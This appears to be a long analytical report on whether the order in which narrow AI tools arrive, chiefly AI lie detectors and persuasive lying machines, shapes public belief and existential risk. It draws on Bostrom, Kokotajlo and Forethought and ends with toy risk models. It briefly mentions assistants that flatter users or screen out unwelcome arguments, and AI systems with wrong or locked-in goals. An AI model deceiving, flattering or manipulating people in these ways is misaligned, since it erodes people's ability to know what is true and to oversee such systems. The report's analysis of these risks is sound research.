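# Does the order in which narrow AI technologies are built affect society's trajectory and existential risk?

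## The question and the terms it uses

AI develops as a long series of narrow abilities, such as translating a contract, spotting a tumour on a scan, writing an advertisement, or finding a flaw in a program. Researchers who study the long-run risks of AI have asked whether the order in which these abilities arrive matters, apart from which ones arrive at all. A common example pairs a reliable lie detector with a machine that produces persuasive lies. Suppose that both will exist by 2040 whatever anyone does. People in 2040 will then have the same two tools whichever came first, so it is not obvious why the order would matter.

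Two imagined histories show why someone might think the order matters. In the first, a country gets the lie detector in 2030. Journalists run speeches through it, courts argue for two years over its results before admitting them as evidence, and voters learn from its mistakes how much to trust it. When an engineered virus appears in 2035, people disagree about closing schools but agree that the virus is real. By the time the lying machine arrives in 2038, the public already has a way to check suspicious claims.

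In the second history, the lying machine arrives in 2030. Five years of tailored lies convince half the country that the other half's newspapers and election officials are frauds, and when the virus appears, that half believes it is a hoax. The detector arrives in 2038. Its first results contradict what many people have come to believe, so they dismiss it as another trick. In 2040 both countries have the same two machines, but they differ in their habits, their institutions and the number of people the virus killed.

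The outcomes of these stories could easily be reversed. Years of lies might have made the second country wary and eager for a detector, while the first might have grown lazy and trusted its detector on everything until somebody learned to fool it. So the stories show that order could matter, but not how much or in which direction.

*Order* means which of two technologies comes into effective use first, and the *gap* is the time until the second does. In both histories the gap is eight years. A gap of two weeks would leave little time for anything to happen, whichever tool came first. The forecasts in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the era of the GPT-3 language model, require a minimum gap, with persuasive AI becoming possible at least a year before AI that can plan over long horizons. The essay's reason is that once such planners exist, what they do will probably matter more than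 persuasion by itself.

*Social epistemology* is the way a society finds out what is true, decides whom to trust and reaches shared beliefs. When a town's water tastes odd, someone complains, a laboratory tests a sample, the local paper prints the result, and residents trust the laboratory enough to boil their water. Any of these steps can fail. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists a decay of these processes among the things that might happen before *general AI*, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The list, which Kokotajlo calls a speculative brainstorm, also includes persuasion tools and lie detectors. He does not treat lie detectors as purely good, since a person who can prove sincerity can make believable threats as well as believable promises.

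The usual definition of *existential risk* is the philosopher Toby Ord's, quoted in *What is existential security*: "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction in an engineered pandemic would qualify, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines an *existential risk factor* as anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe. For example, public disagreement about whether a virus exists kills nobody directly, but it makes a lethal virus harder to stop.

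Lying machines affect existential risk mostly through risk factors of this sort. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which one overwhelming event does the damage, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off a cascade. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The order of AI risks matters* makes a similar argument about timing. AI could start breaking down existing institutions before it surpasses human ability, and people will need those institutions to manage later risks. Both sources describe how the harm could happen but don't measure how likely it is.

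Two more terms describe how an early event can have lasting effects. *Path dependence* means that where a system ends up depends on the order of events as well as on which events occur. After a snowfall, people crossing a field tend to walk in the first walker's tracks, so the path that has formed by spring follows the route that person happened to take. *Lock-in* is a state that sustains itself and is very hard or impossible to leave. If the council paves the path and builders put up houses along it, switching to a shorter route is no longer worth the upheaval. Before the paving, the route was path-dependent but not locked in, because a farmer could still have moved it by putting up a fence. Beliefs might be locked in similarly if people had their AI assistants screen out any argument against what they already think, a possibility that Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) raises.

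### Narrow abilities inside general models

"Narrow" once described a whole machine. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* gives the example of a formula that helps decide who gets parole. Asking it to play chess, even badly, would make no sense. With systems like that, each ability came in a separate machine with its own build date.

One general model can now translate, write code, check claims and draft propaganda, so nobody has to write a separate program for each task. An essay on AI as "normal technology" from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the history of computing as a ladder of generality, where each step reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. On this account, large language models made a translation application almost trivial to build. This report therefore uses *narrow AI technology* to mean an AI application or capability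 directed at one kind of task, whether a specialised system or a general model performs it. *Detection technology* means applications that help people tell true from false, such as lie detection, fact-checking, the detection of fakes and proof of where a picture came from. *Pro-falsehood technology* means applications that make false beliefs easier to create, spread or defend.

The question of order still applies after this change, because turning a model's capability into a product that people use takes further work. According to the same essay, social media recommender systems run on increasingly general models but still need other software around them, which can run to about a million lines of code. A model could be good at two tasks when it is released, yet for years only one of them might be built into a product. The question is harder to answer, though, when the same model can both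 generate false claims and check them.

### Four meanings of "first"

People who say that one technology was built first may have any of four dates in mind:

- the date when someone first demonstrated that it works;
- the date when someone first released it for others to use;
- the date when it was first in wide use;
- the date when people first trusted it enough to act on its output.

These can lie years apart, and two technologies can change places between one date and the next.

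An experiment with a lie detector shows how much they can differ. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, paid people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the lie. They then trained BERT, an open-source language model from Google, on 1,536 of these statements. It classified 66.86% of statements correctly, while people judging without help got 46.47% right, no better than guessing. A modest lie detector therefore existed in the sense that it had been demonstrated.

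The researchers offered some of the judges the algorithm's prediction for £0.05, in a task where a correct answer earned £0.50, and only 31.37% bought it. Relying on the algorithm would have raised an unaided judge's expected winnings by about £0.10, twice the price, but the judges had to guess how reliable it was. With so few buyers, accuracy across the whole group was 50.78%, again no better than chance. An earlier version of the paper, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), infers that low adoption may delay or cancel the disruption that such a tool would otherwise cause.

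Judges could also receive a prediction without trusting it. A different group received the prediction whether they wanted it or not. When it was "lie", 40.18% of them accused the writer, compared with 84.91% of those who had paid for the same advice. Their caution was reasonable, since the algorithm recognised only 52.94% of the true statements. Knowing that a detector existed had little effect. Judges who heard about it but could not get its predictions made accusations in 23.14% of cases, compared with 19.22% for judges who had never heard of it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

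The same gaps appear outside the laboratory. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old for this field, but a technology can still have many users who each use it very little. The essay also describes a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had been demonstrated, released and widely adopted without having the ability people thought it had.

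The sense that matters for this question is *effective use*, the point at which enough people use a tool, and enough people act on the results, to change what a society believes or decides. The other dates matter as steps towards it. A detector doesn't correct anyone's beliefs if it stays in a laboratory, or if everybody owns it but ignores its results. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly argues that the benefits and risks of AI in general arise mainly from deployment. That view is contestable for very advanced systems, which might do harm while their developers are still testing them, but it is much easier to accept for tools that work by changing people's minds.

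A detector could also reach the market a year before a lying machine and still come into effective use later, because it has to gain the trust of the people it protects, one newsroom and one household at a time. A lying machine needs only a few operators, and its targets don't need to know that it exists. It also needs no separate period to gain trust, since gaining trust is its function. *Risks from AI persuasion* defines "highly competent persuasion" as about an even chance that someone who talks to the AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may be lying and may show faked video, will come away trusting it above other sources for the next few days.

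The drawback of the definition is that effective use has no single start date. It comes in degrees and may begin in one country or profession long before another. Release dates are far easier to find, so researchers often have to work with those and debate when effective use began.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

The question contains three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that if the two technologies arrived in the opposite order and everything else stayed the same, people would at some point believe or decide different things, or face a different level of risk. The second is that these effects last until well after both technologies are in effective use. The third is that someone can change the order on purpose.

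If a wave of fraud using cloned voices runs for a year before banks install a filter, and everything then returns to normal, the order of the technologies had only a temporary effect, at least for people who got their money back. But a single irreversible event before a protective technology arrives would make the second claim, that the effects of order can last, true. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case. If the first two claims hold and the third fails, people can prepare for the order they are going to get but cannot choose a better one. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, the strategy of deliberately delaying harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. It depends on all three claims. The third is by far the least settled, and Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) says only that the sequence might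 be fairly malleable.

No single kind of evidence addresses all three. A mathematical model can be used to calculate how much extra risk a gap of a given length adds under stated assumptions, which helps estimate the size of the effect, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold.

Controlled experiments come closest to a clean test of the first claim, because researchers can randomly assign people to see either the falsehood or the correction first. But these experiments are limited in scale. In the lie-detector study, each judge read one statement and spent about four minutes on the whole task. Such studies measure effects on individuals over minutes or weeks. They don't cover courts, newspapers and political parties, where a lasting effect would have to take hold.

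Historical evidence has the opposite strengths. Historians can follow a technology for decades, which provides evidence on the second claim, and past efforts to delay or speed up a technology provide evidence on the third. But each society went through its inventions in only one order, so nobody can observe what a different order would have led to. Historians also write more about the cases where order seems to have mattered than about the many where it made no difference, which biases the sample.

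Systems already in use, such as fact-checking labels on a social network, show how people use a tool when they have something at stake themselves. They provide the best available evidence about uptake and trust. But there is no good comparison for them, because no otherwise identical network introduced the labels late, and the company will have changed many other things in the same year.

Forecasts can help identify which technology is likely to come first and, to a small extent, whether anyone could change that, but they cannot show what follows from the order. They also tend to date the wrong event, because a forecasting question needs an outcome that nobody can dispute. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on performance in mathematics, physics and computer science examinations.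 Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. An examination result marks the date of demonstration, which is the earliest of the four dates, and effective use may come years later.

There is no direct evidence about existential risk, because no existential catastrophe has happened. A study can at most show that the order of development changes a risk factor, such as the share of people who accept a true warning. Any conclusion about how that change affects the probability of catastrophe relies on argument.

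## The argument that order matters even if everything gets built

Put together from the work of several authors, the argument that order affects existential risk has six premises:

1. If research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that the laws of physics allow.
2. They will obtain these capabilities at different times, and more than one order is possible.
3. Some technologies change how much damage others do, or change the society that has to manage them.
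4. What happens in the gap between two technologies therefore depends on which of them is missing.
5. Some of what happens in the gap outlasts it.
6. Some of these lasting effects raise or lower the probability of an existential catastrophe.

If all six hold, two societies that end up with identical technologies can run different risks along the way.

### Why timing is what remains

The first premise is *technological completion*, a conjecture Bostrom has put forward in several publications. The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* limits it to important basic capabilities and adds the condition that scientific and technological work doesn't stop. "Eventually" can mean a long time. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of Charles Babbage, who conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991,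 although workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. The example also supports the second premise, since nothing about the machine itself required the delay.

The conjecture is false if read strictly. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He thinks this hardly matters, because the conjecture concerns what a civilisation is able to do. People may never build a particular lie detector, but they will be able to detect lies if physics and psychology allow it.

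A more serious limitation is that the conjecture covers capabilities but not their effective use. An argument about social epistemology needs the stronger assumption that both technologies come into effective use, which is less certain, as the low demand for the lie detector's predictions showed.

Sandberg also observes that the conjecture amounts to denying path dependence in technology over the very long run. This is compatible with the claim that order matters, because every route could lead to the same set of tools but leave different people owning them.

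Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues for focusing on timing because bans on dangerous technologies are unlikely to hold everywhere. If a technology is commercially valuable and needs no rare materials or large factories, governments probably cannot prevent its development. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a weapon that copies itself in the wild, a single violation could be fatal to humanity. Bostrom concludes that people have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over their order, so he recommends differential technological development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, recalls his earlier proposal to treat AI alignment as the problem of aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, above all the market, with that strategy. Markets need this alignment because buyers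 and investors have no particular reason to want the safest order.

The argument also assumes that a society that discovered every possible technology at once would be safe, and that only certain orders of discovery are dangerous. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about Bostrom's work on dangerous inventions, makes this assumption explicit. If it is right, a good order can get humanity to safety. But there might be a technology that destroys any society that has it, regardless of what other technologies that society has. In that case, a good order would only postpone the catastrophe. Similarly, if the best possible persuasion beats the best possible detection of falsehoods, building the detector first helps only for some years.

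### Superintelligence and nanotechnology

Bostrom's own example of a preferred order concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, and molecular nanotechnology, which could produce bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves. According to Bostrom, a destructive robot of this kind looks considerably easier to design than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period when the weapon existed without a defence. He wants defences in place before many independent powers can attack.

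Bostrom prefers superintelligence to come before nanotechnology because a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the vulnerable period, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allows one possible exception, which is that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, and some people may think that a safer route to superintelligence. He also argues that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so it may as well have the benefits when it faces the other dangers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he adds that a superintelligence could deploy countermeasures against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and would virtually eliminate those risks.

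Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence brings a 20% chance of catastrophe whenever it arrives. Nanotechnology brings a 10% chance if people face it alone, but only 1% if a safe superintelligence helps them. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%.

This advantage depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose that getting it first means rushing, and that rushing raises its risk from 20% to 30%. The chance of surviving both then falls to 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%, and the other order becomes safer. With these numbers, the two orders are equally safe when rushing raises the risk to about 27%.

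Bostrom doesn't recommend a rush. He distinguishes a *state risk*, which builds up the longer people stay in a situation, from a *step risk*, which they take once when moving from one situation to another. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading group notes on his book, he judges the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. On that view, there is time to be careful as long as the technologies still arrive in the right order. Sandberg describes the case for a cautious but speedy approach as still widely debated. He adds that there may be risks that even a superintelligence could not manage, and that its existence might create new ones.

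The rule behind Bostrom's preference also applies to narrow AI, though neither of his technologies is an example of it. Other things being equal, it is better to start with the technology that makes the others safer and gets little safety from them. Detection technology seems to fit, because a good detector limits what a lying machine can do, and building the lying machine first would not make a bad detector any less harmful.

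Some technologies depend on others, which limits the choice of order. The detector in the lie-detector experiment learned from lies that people had written, so it could have existed before any machine could lie. But a detector of AI-generated video usually needs AI-generated videos to learn from, so the realistic choice may be only how soon the detector follows the fakes.

### How a gap can change the outcome

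The simplest effect of a gap is the harm that people suffer while the protective technology is missing. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why this could not have happened, and he thinks it would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the New World. His example assumes that someone would have carried the vaccines across the ocean and offered them to the people there. Harm of this kind tends to grow with the length of the gap. Most of it stops when the gap closes, but the deaths are permanent.

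An early technology can also change how people build, adopt or regulate later ones. It may attract investment, set a technical standard, or prompt laws that also apply to later technologies. Sandberg describes how this can weaken a safety measure that comes late. When the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with code locks in the 1960s, armed forces had already formed their habits around weapons without locks. The military resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been set to all zeros.

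Tools for finding out the truth could suffer in a similar way. In a 2026 article on how AI could change the way people form beliefs, the research organisation Forethought warns that an early but flawed system may be hard to replace because people already trust it. If the first popular fact-checking assistant is careless about medicine and a more careful rival contradicts it two years later, users who have come to rely on the first may well conclude that the rival is the careless one. The rule "detection before falsehood" is therefore too simple, because a flawed early detector can itself do damage.

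A gap can also matter because someone makes an irreversible decision during it, such as starting a war or releasing an AI system that nobody can recall. Forethought lists some decisions that people may face as AI advances, including how to manage AI systems with the wrong goals, whether to give AI systems rights, and how to divide the resources of space. If people make such a decision in a year when lying machines are in use but detectors are not, a detector that arrives the next year cannot undo it. The length of the gap then matters mainly because it affects the chance that such a decision falls within it, but a ten-year gap in a quiet period could do less harm than a six-month gap in a crisis.

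### Will persuasion outrun its countermeasures?

Kokotajlo listed persuasion tools among the possible developments before general AI, and in 2020 he explained why they might improve faster than the defences against them. His examples include systems that test and tailor propaganda, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots retrained to promote a cause, and a "coach" that follows a conversation and tells a human persuader what to say next. Weak versions of most of these already existed, and none requires general AI.

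Some of his reasons are stronger than others. He notes that the balance between attack and defence shifts often, as it has between weapons and armour, but such shifts are just as likely to favour detection. Progress in language models does help persuaders, as he expects, but a model that can write a misleading article can also check articles for errors.

His point about feedback better explains why one side might gain. People have protected themselves from propaganda partly by learning to recognize it, while propagandists had only slow and noisy evidence of what worked. An AI system talking with millions of people can learn within hours which approach works on which kind of person. Fact-checkers rarely get such clear feedback, because they often cannot tell for months whether a correction changed anyone's mind, or even whether it was right.

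Kokotajlo also argues that small improvements can matter. He gives the example of a tool that makes an idea spread 10% better. If the advantage applies each time people pass the idea on, then after ten rounds it has reached about 2.6 times as many new people as a rival without the tool. A rival with the same tool would cancel the advantage, but he expects the tools to be unevenly distributed because large movements will have more money and data to improve them. The likely result is a world with fewer and stronger ideologies. Alternatively, the number of ideologies might stay the same while each becomes harder to leave.

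He considers the hopeful possibility that true claims will win out more often when every side has powerful software for making its case. He thinks this is unlikely, because two decades of widespread internet use didn't seem to have had that effect. But that observation is a personal impression, and many other things changed during those two decades.

His own forecast is much milder than the argument might suggest. He expected persuasion to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving collective reasoning somewhat worse but not ruined. Although he is one of the people who worked out this concern in most detail, he gave only a 5% credence to it mattering more than AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He also doubted that anyone could do much to prevent the problem, but thought that knowing about it would help people prepare. Even a small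 decline may deserve attention, because it makes a society worse at noticing and solving every other problem, including alignment.

### Three paths to general AI

The world will have changed in other ways by the time lying machines and lie detectors arrive. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes three paths that differ in which part of life AI transforms first.

On the *silent intelligence explosion* path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very quickly. Extremely advanced systems then appear in a world whose institutions and habits are much like today's. On the *turbocharged economy* path, AI workers drive rapid growth across many industries before that breakthrough. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability, while many lose their jobs and a few become enormously rich. On the *epistemics first*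 path, people come to use AI to look for information, make decisions and reach agreements. When more powerful systems arrive, governments and the public may understand their situation better than anyone can now.

Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous because people would face the hardest problem without help from earlier AI tools. Early changes to how people find information and coordinate seem desirable, but the article does not treat "epistemics first" as safe in itself. If people come to depend on assistants that mislead them, they will be less able to cope with what follows. An early transformation of this kind could therefore leave people better or worse prepared, depending on how accurate the tools are.

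The turbocharged economy is harder to judge. The Foundation for American Innovation is much more pessimistic about a similar sequence. It starts from the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth in which doubling capital and labour doubles output. Companies could make billions of copies of an AI worker as good as a human expert, which would leave capital as the main limit on growth. The essay predicts that thousands of years of economic change would happen in a couple of months and that some states might collapse. If humanity then fails to manage superintelligence, it will probably be because it had already failed to adapt to earlier AI.

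Both accounts put economic upheaval before superintelligence, but they differ on whether people would gain experience from it or lose the institutions that would have used that experience. This difference is largely due to speed. Courts and ministries might learn a good deal from twenty years of upheaval, but they could hardly learn from two months of it because they meet too rarely. The foundation's essay is a short commentary and offers no evidence for its timetable.

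### Loops that reinforce themselves

The order in which technologies are built can have lasting effects only if something stops societies from ending up where they would have been anyway. Forethought's 2026 article proposes that good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves. People with reliable information can recognise better sources and so become better informed still, while people with unreliable information are poor judges of which sources would help them. The article gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good reasoning reinforcing itself. Its examples for bad reasoning are cults that make members cut off sceptical relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as proof of a conspiracy.

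AI could add its own feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Customers also learn what to expect from early products. If the first popular assistants flatter their users, a company that sells a blunt one may find few buyers. The extreme case would be assistants that screen out unwelcome arguments, which Forethought's *Project ideas* raised as a possible cause of lock-in.

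Forethought infers from these loops that the starting direction matters a great deal. It argues that which AI tools people build, in what order, and who adopts them when could determine whether the world ends up well informed or badly deceived. This is the most direct statement of the link between order and social epistemology, but the evidence for it is thin. The historical examples all involve loops that kept running, though many cults dissolve and many rumours die out. The strength of a loop also matters, because a weak one slows recovery, while a strong one can make two similar societies diverge permanently. Mathematical models can make this difference precise.

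### From worse beliefs to catastrophe

Even if these loops leave a society worse at finding out what is true, several more things have to happen before that leads to an existential catastrophe. For example, a company might be about to release a powerful AI system while its testers warn of a dangerous flaw. A campaign of AI-generated lies would have to convince much of the public that the testers are frauds, and that disbelief would have to affect what the company or the government decides. The release would then have to cause a disaster that a delay would have prevented and from which humanity never recovers.

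Researchers can test, at least on a small scale, whether AI persuasion changes beliefs. Whether releasing an AI system causes a disaster, and whether humanity could recover, depends mostly on the system and its flaws, and little on the lies used to persuade people.

The argument is weakest where it links what the public believes to what the people in charge decide. A few executives, officials and engineers may make the decisions that matter most for existential risk, and they may have better information than everyone else. Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend more on raising the general level of understanding or on improving the judgement of the clearest thinkers. If the judgement of the clearest thinkers matters more, a badly misinformed public might add little to the risk.

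Well-informed people can also make bad decisions. Bostrom notes that people foresaw the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it happened anyway. Each side had reasons to build more weapons however well it understood the danger. Two AI companies in a race could both believe the testers and still release their systems because each feared the other.

The link is stronger than this suggests, for three reasons. First, misinformation can reach the decision-makers too. Forethought expects that those who pollute public information may end up with AI systems trained on it, and Kokotajlo thought that a decline confined to the groups working on AI risk would be almost as bad as a general one. Second, bitter public disagreement can start the wars and revolutions in which leaders make their worst decisions. Third, some protective measures need public consent, and Bostrom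 argues that democracies find it hard to act decisively before anyone has seen a threat do harm. With an existential risk, they can't wait to see that harm, because it might be the existential catastrophe itself.

This last consideration suggests that the order in which tools for detecting and producing falsehoods are built would matter most for a danger that gives no small early warning and takes sacrifices from many people to prevent. Those people would have to believe the experts before the danger is visible. Public belief would matter much less if one well-informed laboratory could fix the danger by itself.

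### Objections and replies

Societies have recovered from bad information before, and optimists can point to two reasons. A large deception takes many people to sustain, and the more it distorts, the more opponents it makes and the fewer accomplices it finds. People who have lost trust in one source also look for better ways to check information. Forethought accepts that these corrections exist but doubts that they will work as well as they used to, because automated propaganda needs few accomplices and can change the information around people faster than they can adapt.

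The reply is only partly convincing, because correction can be automated as well. Forethought itself gives an example in which defence has the natural advantage. Software that traces where a claim came from is hard to fool, so it would still help after politicians had switched to subtler language. Nobody can easily automate users' trust, though. So the objection works much better against the idea that bad beliefs last for ever than against the danger of an irreversible decision, since a society that recovers in ten years can still make a fatal decision in the third year.

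Another objection is that people who encounter machines that lie clumsily may learn to resist better ones later. Sandberg offers some support from car safety. Cars were adopted slowly and unevenly, which let people observe their effects and design protections.

One reply, based on Kokotajlo's point about feedback, is that the machines may learn faster than the people they target. People also learn only from harm they notice, and someone a chatbot has skilfully persuaded may think he simply changed his mind. People can also learn the wrong lesson from fakes, because a public that responds by believing nothing will reject true warnings too. Even so, the objection shows that we should consider more than two orders. It might be best to have weak lying machines first, then good detectors, and then strong lying machines.

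Detection technology might also do more harm than the lies it detects. A government with a reliable lie detector could test every official's loyalty, and a system that finds falsehoods online could just as easily find dissent. Forethought describes AI surveillance that punishes people for thinking along undesirable lines. It also expects unequal access to the best systems, and says an elite might keep good information for itself and deliberately leave everyone else deceived. If such a regime became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom saw a strong initial case for vigorously developing surveillance, along with other information technology, because it would help enforce necessary rules.

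The reply is to specify which detector comes first and who controls it. A public record of where a photograph came from helps a citizen check a minister's claims and gives the minister little new power over the citizen. A device that reads sincerity from a face is far more useful to an interrogator. This reply still supports building some kinds of detection technology first, but it gives up the general rule that detection should come first. The broader claim that order matters is unaffected, because if a dictator gets a lie detector before the public has any protection against it, those two technologies have also arrived in the wrong order.

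The broadest objection is that general AI may arrive before any of these narrow technologies has time to matter. Forethought replies that this relies on the silent path, in which AI goes suddenly from having little effect to having an enormous one. Technological progress seldom happens that way, and existing AI systems already seem close to the kind that could transform large parts of life. People can also adopt a new tool quickly once it is good enough.

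The last of these points is the most doubtful for detectors, which are useless until their users trust them. If trust takes five years and general AI takes three, a detector could exist and still come too late, while a lying machine would have had three years to work. The order would still matter in that case, because the lying machine would come into effective use first and shape the world before general AI arrives. The objection holds fully only if general AI comes before either tool has much effect. Even then, it would matter whether powerful AI arrives before anyone has a method for making it safe, since disaster seems likely if it does, as Sandberg observes.

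## How large the effect could be: simple models

How much order matters depends on how dangerous the gap is, how long it lasts and how strongly habits of belief reinforce themselves. Two small models let us calculate with these quantities. Both use invented numbers, so they are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

### Exposure during the gap

The simpler model counts only the extra danger people face while a protective technology is missing. The *hazard* is the yearly rate at which an existential catastrophe threatens to happen. Call it h when a harmful technology is in use without protection, and h′ when the protection is in use as well. If the harmful technology comes first by g years, the chance of surviving those years is exp(−hg). With the protection ready from the start, it would have been exp(−h′g). Dividing the one by the other gives the factor by which the gap multiplies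 the chance of survival:

exp(−(h − h′)g)

Suppose h is 2%, h′ is 0.5% and the gap is three years. The exponent is −0.015 × 3, or −0.045, and the factor is 0.956. The gap therefore reduces the chance of survival by about 4.4% in relative terms, for example from 80% to about 76%. A three-month gap reduces it by only about 0.4%. At this scale, the reduction is nearly proportional to the length of the gap and to the difference in hazard.

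A hazard of 2% a year is very high. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of progress and catastrophe, sets today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match an often-cited figure. If lying machines raised that hazard by a quarter until detectors arrived, a three-year gap would reduce the chance of survival by less than 0.08%, nearly sixty times less than in the first calculation. The whole difference comes from the hazards, since both calculations use the same formula and the same gap.

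People may also adapt before the protection arrives. Suppose they do, so that the extra danger from the lying machine halves about every seventeen months. A ten-year gap would then reduce the chance of survival by about 3%, compared with about 14% without adaptation, and no gap could reduce it by more than about 3%. A three-month gap has about the same effect with or without adaptation, because people have little time to adapt.

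Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more general version of the formula, in which the hazard can change over time. The chance of survival is the exponential of minus the total hazard over all future time. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it stayed at 0.5% a year for 200 years, the chance of surviving those years would be 37% without the three-year gap and 35% with it. A better order is therefore worth most to a society that is otherwise on course to become safe.

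Part of the hazard may come from irreversible decisions. Suppose a society faces one such decision every ten years on average, and gets it fatally wrong 2% of the time when well informed and 12% of the time when deceived. Deception then adds about 0.1 × 0.10, or one percentage point, to the yearly hazard, and a three-year gap before the detector arrives adds about three points in total. But if the decision is certain to come next year, before the detector, deception adds the full ten points however long the gap is.

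*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an irreversible event of this kind. It considers a society that would normally put more effort into safety once it realised that economic growth was raising the risk of extinction. If a transformative AI's values are locked in before then, the AI may underestimate the danger and the extra safety measures may never be taken.

### A threshold in what people believe

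The exposure model has no memory, because the hazard is the same after the gap closes whichever technology came first. Forethought's argument about self-reinforcing loops needs a model in which beliefs keep moving by themselves. Let x be the share of people who rely on sound sources, and suppose that it changes at the rate

dx/dt = k x(1 − x)(x − 0.5)

The constant k sets the speed of change, and the factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone already relies on the same kind of source. The factor (x − 0.5) sets the direction. When x is above one half, people who rely on sound sources win others over until nearly everyone relies on sound sources, and when x is below one half, their share shrinks towards zero.

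The society starts with x at 60%. The lying machine lowers x by 20 percentage points and the detector raises it by 20, each only once, when it comes into effective use. If both arrive on the same day, they cancel out. The table uses k = 1 per year, so an undisturbed society would go from 60% to 90% in about seven and a half years.

| Which comes first | Gap | x just before the other arrives | x just after | Long-run direction |
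|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying machine | 3 months | 39% | 59% | towards 100% |
| Lying machine | 2 years | 34% | 54% | towards 100% |
| Lying machine | 4 years | 26% | 46% | towards 0% |
| Detector | 3 months | 81% | 61% | towards 100% |
| Detector | 2 years | 89% | 69% | towards 100% |
| Detector | 4 years | 95% | 75% | towards 100% |

If the lying machine comes first, x drops to 40% and keeps falling. The detector adds 20 points, so the society recovers only if x is still above 30% when the detector arrives. The critical gap is therefore the time x takes to fall from 40% to 30%. Integrating the equation shows that k times this gap equals the change in 2 ln[(x − 0.5)²/(x(1 − x))], which is 2 ln(0.1905/0.0417), or 3.04, so the gap is about 3/k years. If the detector comes first, x rises from 80%, and the later loss of 20 points always leaves it at 60% or more, so the society recovers after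 a gap of any length.

With k equal to 1, societies with two-year and four-year gaps differ by only eight points just after the detector arrives. About eleven years later, one is at 90% and the other at 10%.

The critical gap is longer in a society that changes more slowly. If society would need 37 years to go from 60% to 90%, k is 0.2 and the critical gap is about 15 years, so a three-year gap would do no lasting damage. But automated propaganda might raise k by spreading beliefs faster. The critical gap also depends on the starting point. It is 1.3/k if x starts at 55% and 5.9/k if x starts at 65%. If x starts above 70%, the lying machine cannot push it below one half, and both orders end well.

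The detector's quality can matter more than when it arrives. If it adds 15 points instead of 20, the critical gap shrinks to 1.7/k. If k is 1, a 20-point detector that arrives after two and a half years saves the society, while a rushed 15-point detector that arrives after two years is too late.

All of these results depend on the assumption that beliefs move away from the halfway point. Suppose that they drift back to a normal level instead:

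dx/dt = −r(x − m)

Here m is the normal level and r is the speed of return. Suppose m is 60% and r is 1 per year. If the lying machine comes first by four years, x falls to 40%, recovers to almost 60%, jumps to almost 80% when the detector arrives, and then returns to about 60%. If the detector comes first by four years, x rises to 80%, falls back to just above 60%, drops to about 40% when the lying machine arrives, and then recovers. Five years after the second technology arrives, x is within 0.2 percentage points of 60% in both cases.

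The total amount of bad information is also the same in both orders. The dip in information quality after the lying machine arrives is the same size as the rise after the detector arrives, and order changes only when each occurs. Order therefore affects the risk of catastrophe only if people face a dangerous decision during the dip. Building the detector first doesn't prevent the dip, because most of the detector's benefit has worn off by the time the lies begin.

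Real technologies keep affecting society while they are in use, not just once. A lying machine that stayed in use would hold x down for as long as nothing counteracted it. In the model without a threshold, the machine would lower m until the detector raised it again, and both orders would still end at the same level. With a threshold, the result would depend on which side of it the society was on when both technologies were in use.

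### How early users can decide for later ones

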